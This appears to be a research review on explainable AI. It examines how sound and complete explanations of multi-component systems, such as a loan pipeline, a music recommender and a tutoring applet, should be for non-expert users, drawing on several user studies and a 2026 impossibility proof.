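# Soundness and Completeness in Explaining Multi-Component AI Systems to Non-Experts

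## What soundness and completeness mean when a system has several parts

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to explain to people what an AI system does and why. Most of its methods deal with one model at a time. A model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. Many systems in everyday use chain several models together. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) gives the example of a bank that uses a customer's bank statements and credit score to predict whether the customer qualifies for a loan. The credit score is often itself the output of a predictive model. Applicants who ask why the bank turned them down are then asking about both models, though they may know of only one.

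A full answer would be longer than most applicants want to read, so whoever writes it has to omit or simplify details. An explanation is sound if what it states is true of the system, and complete if it leaves nothing out. These definitions are easy to apply to a single model, but with two or more it is harder to tell what a complete explanation would have to include.

### Explanations, components and mental models

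Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four earlier definitions of an explanation and merged them into one. They define an explanation as information that helps a representative member of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. One of the older definitions required an explanation to make any member of the group understand. Under the new one, a partial answer counts, because explaining usually takes several exchanges. The right explanation also depends on the target group. In the paper's running example, the owner of a smart coffee machine and its maintenance worker need different accounts of the same fault. The target group in this report is non-expert users, meaning people who use a system or are affected by it and have no training in building one.

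The same paper later tightens its definition to require that the information be "provably correct", which is too strict for judging simplified explanations. An account with one false sentence would not count as an explanation at all, so nobody could ask how much harm that sentence does. The looser definition treats truth as a separate quality that comes in degrees.

Leue and colleagues cite an old engineering standard that defines a system as a collection of components that together perform some function. Here, a component means a part with its own input, method and output, such as a classifier, a filter or a ranking step. Where one component ends and the next begins is partly up to the person explaining. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters in roughly 100 layers. An engineer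 might treat every layer as a component, but for a non-expert the whole network is one component that takes in a photo and outputs a label.

An explanation is meant to improve the user's mental model, the picture of how a system works that a person uses to predict and control it. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) give the example of a person who believes that a computer displays whatever they type and keeps it once they press "save". That person can predict that switching off without saving will lose the work. They call a model functional if it covers only how to use the system, and structural if it also covers how and why the system works. They also cite a study by Tullio and colleagues of software that predicted whether office workers were available. Users often tried to fit contradictory evidence into their existing picture of the software,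 so a bad first explanation may be hard to undo.

### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

Soundness and completeness are terms from formal logic. A deductive system is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. Kulesza and colleagues applied both terms to explanations. An explanation is sound ("nothing but the truth") to the extent that each of its elements is true of the underlying system, and complete ("the whole truth") to the extent that it describes all of that system.

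The completeness of an explanation is a matter of degree, as the word "extent" implies, whereas in logic a system is either complete or not. Hardly anyone wants a fully complete explanation. Gilpin and colleagues point out that one can always give a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network by listing all its parameters and mathematical operations. For ResNet, that means about ten billion operations for a single image.

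Two cases from the 2013 paper show how soundness differs from completeness. If a system adds up weighted evidence but the explanation presents it as a set of rules, the explanation is less sound because it describes a simpler model than the real one. If a music recommender draws on a group of listeners with similar taste but the explanation shows only some of them, the explanation is less complete. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives two more examples. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree reduces soundness. The tree is a surrogate model, which imitates the real model and takes its place in the explanation. Explaining a model with 10,000 features (the pieces of information it uses) as if it used only the ten most informative ones reduces completeness.

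An explanation that leaves out part of a system is incomplete, but the omission makes it unsound only if the wording denies that the rest exists. If a system uses 10,000 words, "These ten words counted most" is true, although it omits the other 9,990. "The system only uses these ten words" is false, so a single adverb like "only" can make a short explanation unsound as well as incomplete.

### Why the trade-off has three sides

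The 2015 paper by Kulesza and colleagues describes an approach in which a program shows the user why it made a prediction, such as sorting an email into a certain folder, and the user corrects the program's reasoning directly. The paper gives three principles for these explanations: be sound, be complete, but don't overwhelm.

Without the third principle, there would be no trade-off to make. A full technical specification is as sound and complete as an explanation can be, but it fails because nobody reads it. The 2013 paper explains this with the Attention Investment Model, a theory that people work through a demanding explanation only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the time it takes and the risk of getting nothing for it. The attention a writer can count on therefore depends on what readers can do with the explanation. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and colleagues in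 which users had no direct control over a system's reasoning and showed very little interest in explanations of any type. A loan applicant with a right of appeal presumably has more patience for an explanation than someone wondering why a system recommended a song.

When attention is limited, a writer can simplify an explanation by omitting something true, which makes it less complete, or by replacing it with something simpler but less accurate, which makes it less sound. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, contrast only comprehensibility and completeness, and remark that all explanations are in a sense "wrong" because they simplify. This conflates omission with inaccuracy, since an explanation that leaves out half the system can still consist entirely of true sentences.

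Another option is sometimes to simplify the system itself. EluciDebug, the email program from the 2015 paper, could have used up to 50 words to tell its two topics apart. In tests, it classified no better with 50 words than with 10, so the researchers started it with 10, few enough to show the user all of them. People explaining a system that somebody else built can rarely do this.

### What an explanation can contain, and how much of it

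To measure completeness, both Kulesza papers use a list of information types from the researchers Lim and Dey. An explanation with more of the types is more complete. The 2013 experiment used four of them, and the 2015 program added "what if", which is useful to people trying to change how a classifier behaves. Applied to the loan, with invented details, they look like this:

| Type | Question it answers | Loan example |
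|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What information can the system use? | Bank statements and the credit score |
| Model | How does the system work overall? | One model produces the credit score; a second weighs it together with the bank statements |
| Why | What led to this particular result? | The low credit score counted most against this applicant |
| Certainty | How confident is the system? | It put the chance of repayment at 55% |
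| What if | What would other inputs have led to? | With a score 40 points higher, the application would have passed |

Counting types reveals little about where an explanation's gaps are. Gaps can be in coverage, meaning which components the explanation mentions, or in depth, meaning how much it tells the reader about each one. An explanation that omits the credit-scoring model has a gap in coverage, while one that mentions the model but not how it works has a gap in depth. An applicant who has never heard of the scoring model has no reason to ask whether its data are right, but one who knows only that it exists at least knows where to send a complaint.

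This split between coverage and depth is not established, and the sources mix the two. The 2013 experiment raised completeness by adding whole types of information, including an overview of the entire process, and by showing 10 or 15 similar listeners instead of 5. The extra listeners add depth to a component that every version of the explanation already mentioned, while the overview adds more to coverage, but the experiment treats both as movement along one scale. The 2015 paper even places a question of depth under soundness, since one check it proposes is whether the user can "drill down" from a term in the model's formula to the terms behind it. The distinction matters little for a single model. It begins to matter when an explanation can leave out components, as with a tutoring system whose designers chose not to explain part of its mechanism.

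### Other meanings of "completeness"

The meaning of "completeness" varies a good deal between authors, and Gilpin and colleagues' usage is the most likely to cause confusion. For them, the goal of completeness is to describe a system's operation accurately, and an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They contrast this with interpretability, which is roughly ease of understanding. A decision tree that imitates a neural network almost perfectly does well on completeness by their standard, but it would rate lower on soundness by the standard of the Kulesza papers because it describes a different model. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) follows Gilpin and colleagues' usage and refers to a "correct (complete)" explanation. When either work reports a conflict between completeness and interpretability,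 "completeness" largely means accuracy.

Other papers use the same two terms with different meanings. In *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), completeness measures how well an explanation generalises, for instance from one person's case to a similar one. *Why Not?* (2026), on software that plans missions, uses a much narrower definition, in which an explanation of why a plan is impossible is complete if the constraints it cites are jointly enough to rule the plan out, even if it doesn't mention the rest of the planner. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), completeness requires enough detail about a model's variables and values to understand what it is actually doing, which is close to depth. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) restates Kulesza's term as the identification of all the underlying causes. Using "coverage" instead would not avoid the ambiguity, because *Unifying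 VXAI* (2025), a review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, uses that word for a different quality.

### What several components add

Hand-offs are the most obvious addition. One component's output becomes the next one's input, and information gets lost. The bank receives the credit score as a number. An explanation of the bank's model can show that the score was low and counted heavily, but not why it was low, because the reasons are in another model, which may belong to another institution that treats it as proprietary.

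Some components also run only before the user starts using the system. In EluciDebug, a selection step picked the ten words before anyone saw a prediction. A word it left out doesn't affect any later prediction unless the user adds it by hand. An explanation built from a single run of the system will tend to miss a step like this because it isn't part of that run.

Some components can overrule others. Suppose the bank also has a fraud check that blocks an application regardless of the loan model's result. If the check blocks an application, even an entirely true account of the loan model does not explain why it was blocked.

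Explaining each part of a system separately does not explain the whole. Winikoff (2024), in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, illustrates this with an imaginary self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. The car has a component for sensing and control, one with rules for common situations, and a planner for unusual ones. The sensing component detects an obstacle, but because there is a car close behind, it does not brake to a stop and passes the problem to the rules. The rules find no safe lane change and pass the problem to the planner. The planner prioritizes pedestrians, then vehicles with people in them, then property, so it selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option. Each step is defensible on its own, but the collision happened because the image processing never classified the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as a human being. An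 explanation of the planner alone would be sound but would leave out this cause. Winikoff concludes that explaining single components is necessary but not sufficient, and that an explanation of one module needs to refer to any other modules it depends on, so that follow-up questions can be directed to the right module.

*Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) similarly distinguishes an internal explanation, which gives the reasons for one subsystem's behaviour, from a system-wide explanation, which is a mostly causal chain running through the subsystems. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why this chain is hard to assemble when AI agents plan and act over many steps. The subsystems' explanations come in formats that can't be compared directly, such as highlighted pixels for the vision subsystem and a log of actions for the one that uses tools. A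 mistake in perception may cause a visible failure only seven steps later. When many users' requests run at once, a failure can leave thousands of subsystem explanations to sort through. These three papers argue from examples and design considerations, and none measures how often explanations of single subsystems mislead people.

There is also a partial counterexample. Chen and colleagues built a method for passing credit and blame back through a series of models, and in a simple chain the sums do come out. Suppose an applicant's loan rating is 10 points below a typical applicant's, and 6 of those points are due to the credit score. The credit score is 30 points below the typical one, and 20 of those are due to late payments. Each missing credit point then costs 6/30, or a fifth, of a loan point, so late payments account for 4 of the 10. (The figures are invented; the full method averages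 over many comparison cases.)

But the separate accounts lack the conversion rate. An applicant holding a report from each company would read that late payments subtracted 20 points and that the credit score subtracted 6, in different units and with no way to convert between them. Someone has to do that conversion where one system passes its result to the next. The arithmetic is also easier here because the chain runs in one direction and passes along numbers. The agents that Zhu and colleagues describe work in loops, where an output changes the context for the next decision, and it is much less clear what the equivalent sum would be.

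The hand-offs between components are part of the system, so an explanation that omits them is less complete, even if it describes every component accurately. Non-expert users are unlikely to fill the gap themselves. The 2015 paper cites earlier work in which users often struggled to understand how the parts of a system interact, and Kulesza and colleagues suggest that explanations showing these connections may help.

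## What experiments show about the trade-off

In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues tested the trade-off by building a music recommender with two components. They explained it in four ways that differed in soundness and completeness, and examined what people understood. Only seventeen people took part, so the results are suggestive rather than conclusive. Larger experiments have tested parts of the same question, and a 2026 proof shows that some combinations are impossible however good the writer is.

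### A recommender with two components

Each participant first named five artists they would like to hear on a playlist. The recommender's first component then searched the listening records of about 200,000 users of Last.fm, a music website, for the 15 people whose listening overlapped most with the participant's list. It chose the 20 other artists those people played most often. This method is known as "nearest neighbours".

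The second component chose songs from a pool of 500, made up of the 25 most popular songs by each of the 20 artists. It predicted which ones the participant would like using 100 decision trees, each a series of questions about a song's features, such as its tempo, loudness or key. Each tree was trained on a different random selection of songs. The system's certainty about a song was the share of trees that predicted the participant would like it, and the eight songs with the highest certainty went on the playlist.

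The 15 similar listeners supplied the artists, and their favourite songs also served as the examples from which the trees learned what the participant might like. The favourites of 15 very different listeners served as counterexamples. A participant could understand each component separately without knowing that the same 15 similar listeners influenced both.

Participants listened to their playlist with the explanations on paper in front of them. After every song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it.

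The researchers varied soundness by changing the sheet about the choice of song. The most sound version described the 100 trees and showed four of them as examples. The medium version explained a surrogate model, a single tree trained to imitate the 100. The least sound version explained a simpler surrogate that used only one feature, such as loudness. Kulesza and colleagues compare this version to a movie recommender that explains its choices by genre.

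To vary completeness, they changed how many of the 15 similar listeners the participant saw, and whether the sheets included the system's certainty and a flowchart of the whole process. Everyone got a full list of the features that the system could use. There were five people in the middle group and four in each of the others:

| Group | Sheet on song choice | Similar listeners shown | Certainty | Flowchart |
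|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | The real 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Middle | One tree imitating the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | The real 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | A one-feature imitation | 15 | Yes | Yes |

### What the participants understood

In an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, the group given the sound and complete explanation had three of the top four scores for understanding, while most of the middle group scored near the bottom. Scores were the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, and nobody got above 8.4. In the final questionnaire, only members of the sound and complete group correctly described how the system chose songs. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the sound and complete explanation to overwhelm people and the middle one to work best.

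Completeness seemed to help. People in the two high-completeness groups mentioned an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used, compared with 4.3 in the other two groups. They also named fewer features that it did not use, 4.6 compared with 6.3. This is slightly odd, because all four groups had the same full list of features. Either the additional sheets helped people make sense of the list, or the difference is partly due to chance, which is quite possible with eight people in one pair of groups and nine in the other.

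The flowchart looks like the most useful addition. Few people consulted it, but half of those who did then described the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. It was also the only sheet that showed how the components fitted together. The certainty figure seems not to have improved understanding, since only two people mentioned it, once each.

More soundness made almost no difference to how many features people got right or wrong, but it left them with more questions. People in the two high-soundness groups expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times each, against 3.3 in the other groups. The sound but incomplete group had some of the worst scores for understanding. One of its members said at the end that she was still trying to grasp the sheet about the trees.

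Every participant in every group at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One had read the complete list of features several times but still asked whether it took lyrics into account. She read the list again and concluded that the recommender probably did not. Apparently, nobody could tell from the list alone that it was complete.

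People were also poor at judging the explanations. Participants rated on 21-point scales how accurate the explanations were and whether they included all the important information, and the two answers differed by only 1.5 points on average. Trust ratings combined both answers, and the three lowest came from the group given complete but unsound explanations. This group correctly rated its explanations as inaccurate but wrongly rated them as incomplete. One participant couldn't understand why the sheet kept going back to loudness and never mentioned energy or anything else. Implausible simplification in one place seems to have damaged trust in the rest, including the accurate parts. Asking users whether an explanation is complete will therefore reveal little about whether it is.

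### Should a writer cut soundness first?

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that a sound and complete explanation is a surprisingly good choice even for something as low-stakes as music. But they advise reducing soundness and preserving completeness if tests show that the intended users don't find such an explanation worth their attention.

The advice is based largely on how worthwhile people found the explanations, which the researchers measured by subtracting ratings of effort and frustration from ratings of benefit. The group given complete but unsound explanations scored highest, more than three times as high as either the middle group or the group given sound but incomplete explanations. It also had the second-highest average score for understanding, and understood the choice of artists better than any other group.

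However, the advice combines two claims, and the experiment gives some support to the first but much weaker support to the second. The first is that reducing completeness does harm. The fair comparison is between the two groups that saw the real 100 trees, since they differed only in completeness, and the group with more complete explanations did much better. The second is that reducing soundness is an acceptable compromise. The fair comparison for this claim is between the two groups with the most complete explanations. The less sound version made the effort seem more worthwhile, but people understood less overall and trusted the explanations less. Each comparison is between two groups of four people.

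Fewer people understood the choice of artists as soundness went up, but this may be because fewer of them had the flowchart that explains that choice. Everyone in the low-soundness group received the flowchart, compared with only half of the people in the high-soundness groups. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the difficult sheet about the trees distracted people from the flowchart, because those in the high-soundness groups looked at the flowchart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times in the low-soundness group. But if the 0.8 average covers both high-soundness groups, as the wording implies, it includes the half who never received the flowchart. The sheet may still have distracted people, since those in the high-soundness groups spent more time with it and went back to earlier copies of it during 1.9 songs on average, compared with 0.7 in the low-soundness group.

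The high-completeness explanations also combined more neighbours, a certainty figure and a flowchart, so any one of these could have produced the benefit. No participant got an explanation that was low in both soundness and completeness, although many products offer exactly that. Kulesza and colleagues mention the music service Pandora, which explained its recommendations in a single sentence. Without such a group, the experiment cannot show how a very short explanation compares with the four it tested.

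The advice is meant for users who don't want to pay attention, but the participants sat with a researcher who questioned them after every song. People who would close an explanation after two seconds may respond to it very differently. The paper's abstract also links very low soundness to higher mental demand, which would weaken the case for reducing soundness, but the paper gives no separate figure for this.

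Perhaps the biggest gap is that every simpler version of the song sheet was also less accurate. Even the most sound version was selective, showing only four of the 100 trees. A shorter version could have stayed sound by telling participants that 93 of the 100 trees predicted they would like the song and naming the features that came up most often. Kulesza and colleagues didn't test that option, so we can't conclude from their results that simplifying an explanation requires making it less accurate.

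### Fifteen more minutes of true detail

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), an earlier experiment, shows the effect of giving people more true information. For five days, 62 people had access to a different music recommender, AuPair. They could create radio stations and correct them, for instance by asking for more energetic songs or telling the system to prefer garage rock. Only one participant had any prior familiarity with computer science.

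One group got a 15-minute tutorial on how to use AuPair. The other got the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how the system worked. For example, both groups learned that the system would play music by similar artists, but only the second learned that it measured similarity by weighing the words people used to describe each artist. The "soundness" in the study's subtitle refers to the participants' mental models. The experiment varied the completeness of the explanations, since one group heard more about the system and neither heard a deliberately false version.

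The group given the longer tutorial, which explained AuPair's inner workings, scored significantly higher on questions about which action would best steer the system, both straight after the tutorial and five days later. They did not report a higher workload. Leaving out the inner workings also did not make the system feel simpler. When choosing words to describe AuPair, the group with the longer tutorial tended to complain that it was "simplistic" and "annoying", while the other group was more likely to find it "confusing" and "overwhelming".

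Five days of use did not make up for the missing information. Neither group's understanding changed significantly, but the less informed group's confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. By the end, the two groups' confidence did not detectably differ. A user who has got used to a system may therefore wrongly feel no need for an explanation.

Participants' satisfaction with the music wasn't significantly related to which tutorial they had received or to how well they understood the system at the end. It was weakly related to how much their understanding had improved over the five days, but this accounted for only about 6% of the variation in satisfaction and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AuPair's small music library may have obscured any effect, as one participant called the system excellent but wanted more music.

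These results support giving people more than a minimal explanation when a human tutor has 15 minutes set aside to explain the system. They don't show that users would read the same information on a screen while trying to do something else.

### Describing a system and predicting it

More true information can also hinder understanding. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) showed 124 people a program playing a simple strategy game. None of the participants were computer science students or had taken a course on AI. The program had learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with points as rewards. At each of 14 moments in the game, it had to choose which of four objects to attack. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did, with or without an explanation.

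The study tested two kinds of explanation. One showed a set of bars for each possible attack, with the points that the program expected to gain or lose for different reasons, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The other used heat maps of the game board to highlight the objects that most affected the program's estimates. To make these maps, the researchers altered one object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how much the estimate changed. Some participants saw the bars, some the maps, some both and some neither.

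Anderson and colleagues drew on the principles of soundness and completeness from the Kulesza papers in an experiment with about thirty people in each group. They avoided simplified stand-ins for the program's reasoning, so the groups differed mainly in how much they saw. This makes the study a useful complement to the 2013 experiment.

At the end, participants described in their own words how the program made decisions. Those who had seen both explanations did significantly better than those who had seen neither. The two types seemed to reveal different things. The program had an odd flaw left over from training, when it sometimes made random moves. It predicted that it would lose points for hitting its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight people noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. The maps seemed to help people notice that the program became reckless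 when it was about to lose. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps.

More explanation did not always help people predict what the program would do. At three of the 14 decisions, people who had both explanations made the worst predictions, and people who had none made the best. At one of these decisions, the program simply attacked the weakest enemy. A participant without explanations gave exactly that reason. One with both predicted wrongly after trying to combine the program's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health. The extra information helped at other decisions. For example, people who had seen the bars were better at anticipating that the program would mostly ignore enemy tanks.

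Mental demand was significantly higher for people who saw the bars than for those who saw only the maps. People who saw both also felt more pressed for time than expected from the separate effects of the bars and the maps. Combining the two may itself add time pressure, but this group also had more material of each kind to get through, including up to four rows of maps, while the maps-only group had one. Everyone had at most eight minutes for each decision after the first, so some people may have run out of time.

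In their 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues measured what people could say about a recommender, and more complete explanations did well on that kind of measure in both experiments. If they had asked people to predict the next song, the sound and complete group might have lost some of its lead. A writer should decide whether users need to describe the system, for instance to file a complaint, or to predict what it will do next, because the best amount of detail may differ.

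### Which true details people want

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, shortened explanations by removing true statements, without adding anything less accurate in their place. The explanations came from a system that uses logical rules to reach conclusions about the weather and illegal activity at sea. A full record of its reasoning is accurate but tedious, so the researchers wrote three rules for shortening it. One removed repetitions and trivial steps of logic. Another removed the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion, such as the definition of illegal fishing. The third removed background knowledge.

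In one online study, researchers showed 123 people pairs of shorter and longer explanations and analysed the ratings of 111. In ten of the 18 comparisons, people rated the longer explanation significantly higher on all five questions, which covered topics such as understanding, sufficient detail and trust. The significance threshold was 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05. The kind of content removed seems to have mattered more than the amount. Removing repetitions made no significant difference, and 65% of the people who compared those two versions thought the longer one contained nothing extra. Removing the connecting rules tended to lower ratings. One participant found an explanation about fog without these rules "disjointed", because it listed conditions without saying what they led to.

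The value of background knowledge depended on the case. Few people needed to be told that 35 degrees is more than 25. But in a forecast of asthma caused by thunderstorms, at least one participant found the humidity level useful because it helped explain how the asthma could arise. Five people with a defence background had similar preferences overall and also disliked repetition and obvious steps.

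The connecting rules are similar to the flowchart in the music experiment, since both show how the pieces fit together. But Blom and colleagues measured only what people preferred, which they say may differ from what helps people make a decision, so their results don't establish that connections are the last thing a writer should cut. In the game experiment, the participants with the most information also had an explanation that looked richer, and it didn't always help them.

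### Trust after a disappointing result

More detail can affect people's trust in an explanation differently from their understanding of it. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied this in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. The students, 103 according to the marketing publication WARC, received one of three levels of information about their grade. According to the website The Living Library, the highest level included a paragraph about the grading process, the raw scores from other students, and the exact adjustments behind the final grade.

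Students who got a lower grade than they had expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how the grading worked. A medium amount of information restored their trust, but the highest level undid that benefit. For students whose grade met their expectations, the amount of information made no difference to trust. The Living Library's account omits this difference between the two groups, which makes the result sound like a general law about too much transparency.

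This only appears to contradict the music experiment, where the people with the most sound and complete explanations trusted them most. Unlike the participants in that experiment, the students had lost something, and the additional information they received consisted of figures about their own case, not a description of another part of the mechanism. Such figures give a disappointed person something specific to object to. Kizilcec had predicted that an account of the procedure would increase trust and that further information about the outcome would reduce it.

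The lower trust may not have been a bad result. If a student saw from the raw scores that one classmate had been unfairly harsh, distrust would be reasonable. An applicant who has been refused a loan is in a similar position to the disappointed students, and may need the information that makes the bank look worse. The experiment provides evidence about how the amount of detail affects people's trust in a system, but not about how much detail they should get.

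### What no explanation can achieve

In all these experiments, somebody chose to shorten the explanations. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) examines whether a short explanation could ever capture an AI system's behaviour exactly. It proves that four conditions cannot all hold: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable to humans, and the explanation is completely faithful to its behaviour. The proof depends on precise definitions of these conditions, some of which are narrower than the wording here suggests.

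An explanation is *completely faithful* if a fixed computer program could read it and calculate, to any desired precision, how likely the AI is to produce each possible output. The explanation can be in ordinary language as long as the program can interpret it.

*Performance* is the AI's log-perplexity, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the right output. Lower is better. An AI that gives the right output a probability of one in eight scores 3 bits, and one that is certain of the right output scores 0.

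*Complexity* here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce the right output from the input. A text that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because one line of code can print it, while a long text with no such pattern has high complexity.

*Interpretability* is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use one of its requirements, that the explanation be short. They calculate that a person reading around the clock could read about 4 billion bits in a year. Even a small language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits, so a full list of its parameters would take seven years to read.

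The argument has four steps:

1. Start with a completely faithful explanation. By definition, a program can use it to calculate the probability of every output.
2. Use these probabilities to give each output a code, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. The code for the right output then needs about as many bits as the AI's performance score. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, achieves this to within a few symbols.
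3. Combine the explanation, this code and a fixed decoding program. Together they form a program that produces the right output.
4. This program can't be shorter than the shortest program that does the same job. So the performance score and the length of the explanation must together be at least about as large as the complexity of the right output.

In symbols, for an input x and its right output y:

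−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability the AI gives the right output, |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the maximum number of bits per character, and C(y|x) is the complexity. The second logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends, and c is a constant that is the same for every AI and every input. The inequality also holds for averages over many inputs.

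Suppose, using invented figures, that the right output has a complexity of 100,000 bits and the AI has a complexity of 30,000 bits. Ignoring the small logarithm and the constant, a completely faithful explanation of the behaviour on a single input then needs at least 70,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. An explanation that covers all inputs must be at least as long as the longest explanation needed for any single input, give or take a constant.

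For a system like the bank's, however, the inequality barely constrains explanations. A loan decision has only two possible outputs, and a very short program can produce either, so the complexity and the minimum length of the explanation are both tiny. Even "The model is certain to refuse this application" would count as completely faithful, although it gives no reason. Suzuki and Wang point out that their proof also covers a system's internal states if they are treated as part of the output. Including the credit score this way would add only about ten bits, because it is a three-digit number. The proof is much more relevant to chatbots and image generators, whose outputs are long.

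Even there, the limit matters only when the AI has learned a great deal that no short program could reproduce. If a question has many equally good replies and chance determines which one counts as right, the complexity goes up, but so does the AI's performance score, and the explanation need not get any longer. Suzuki and Wang construct an artificial example to show that complexity can exceed pure randomness by any amount, but they concede that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of a real environment. The claim that everyday language is complex enough is therefore a hypothesis, though a plausible one, since programs could not write decent text before large language models.

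The proof also leaves open the case that matters most to someone writing for non-experts, an explanation that is partial but true. Complete faithfulness requires an explanation to be both fully sound and fully complete. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts that matter for the application, which gives up completeness, but they also accept surrogate models as a solution, which gives up soundness. (A bank could make the surrogate's explanation completely faithful by letting the surrogate make the decisions, but it would probably make worse ones.)

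Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations "will continue to be unfaithful", but only in the sense that explanations will not capture everything. Their proof does not imply that a writer must say anything false, and it sets no minimum length for a partial explanation. They leave it to future work to measure how faithful a partial explanation is and to find what limits apply to it.

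## A tutoring system that left part of its mechanism unexplained

The Adaptive CSP applet is a tutoring program for computer science students. It tracks how each student uses it and offers a hint when it predicts that the student is learning less than they could. Three algorithmic components together produce each hint. In *Toward XAI for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Putnam, Riegel and Conati (2020) describe an explanation they added to the hints. It covers two of the components in detail and only sketches the third. An expanded version of the paper, with a control group, appeared in 2021.

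In the music experiment, the researchers made some explanations incomplete to study the effect. The applet's designers were in a situation more common for writers, with a working system to explain and more to say about it than students were likely to read.

### The program and its hints

The goal in a constraint satisfaction problem (the "CSP" in the name) is to find a set of values that meets certain conditions. Suppose meetings A and B can each start at 1, 2 or 3 o'clock, and A must start before B. The applet teaches AC-3, an algorithm that checks one condition at a time and crosses out values that cannot work. Here it crosses out 3 o'clock for A, because B could not start later, and 1 o'clock for B, because A could not start earlier. Each meeting still has two possible times, so the algorithm splits the problem into cases, such as A at 1 and A at 2, and works on each.

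The screen shows the problem as a network in which lines called arcs stand for the conditions. A student can click on an arc to check it, go through the algorithm in small steps, let the program run through all the arcs automatically, or press Reset. A student who always picks the automatic option may learn very little from watching the program solve every problem. The hints target habits like this one, and they already worked before explanations were added. In an earlier trial with two groups of 19 students, the group that got hints learned the algorithm better than the group that didn't, and followed about 73% of the hints.

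### Three components

The behaviour discovery component ran before any of the later students used the system. It used the logs of 110 earlier students who had worked without hints and had taken a test before and after. It turned each log into a list of numbers, such as how often the student pressed Reset and how long they paused after clicking an arc. A clustering algorithm then grouped students with similar numbers, while making sure that the groups differed in how much their members had learned. This produced two groups, labelled "higher learning" and "lower learning".

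Kardan and Conati's *Evaluation of a Data Mining Approach to Providing Adaptive Support* gives more detail about an earlier version of the program, built from the logs of 65 students. That version grouped students with a variant of k-means, an algorithm that starts with a guess at the centre of each group. It then assigns every student to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its members, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing.

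The program then searched each group for association rules, which are combinations of habits typical of that group. According to one rule from the earlier version, a student who rarely clicks on arcs and barely pauses afterward belongs with the lower learners. Each rule's weight depended on how common the pattern was in its group and how well it set that group apart from the other. The 110 logs produced four rules for higher learning and fifteen for lower learning. A human designer used these rules to write nine pieces of advice, such as using Reset less often or spending more time thinking after each small step.

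User classification runs while a new student works. After every action, the applet updates the student's numbers, checks which rules they match and predicts which of the two groups the student belongs to. The prediction can change from one action to the next.

The applet selects a hint only if it predicts lower learning. Several pieces of advice usually apply at once, so the applet ranks them and shows only the top one to avoid overwhelming the student. The student then has 40 actions to change their behaviour. If they don't, the applet repeats the advice more forcefully, for example by highlighting the arcs the student should click.

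### From a student's actions to a hint

The example in the paper is a hint telling a student to use Reset less. To classify this student, the applet calculated a score for each group:

score = Σ (wᵢ × tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over all the rules of the group. The weight of a rule is wᵢ, and tᵢ is 1 if the student's behaviour matches the rule and 0 if it does not. (The formula printed in the paper has the 1 and the 0 the wrong way round, but the page that students saw describes the calculation correctly.)

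The student matched none of the rules for higher learning and five of the rules for lower learning, so the scores were:

- Higher learning: 0 / 376 = 0
- Lower learning: 432 / 1383 ≈ 0.312

The applet chose the lower learning group because it had the higher score. The page showed this score as 0.313, perhaps because the applet used unrounded weights.

Without dividing by the total weight, students would tend to be labeled lower learners simply because that group has almost four times as many rules as the other. With the division, this student could have avoided the label by matching higher-learning rules with a total weight of only 118, since 118/376 is about 0.314.

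The applet chose the hint by adding up the weights of the rules behind each piece of advice. The advice to use Reset less often scored 98, the advice to use the automatic option less often scored 87, and the advice to pause longer after small steps scored 18. Four rules contributed to the 98. The rule with the largest weight, 40, was based on frequent use of Reset alone. The other three, with weights of 18, 21 and 19, combined Reset use with another habit, such as frequent use of the automatic option.

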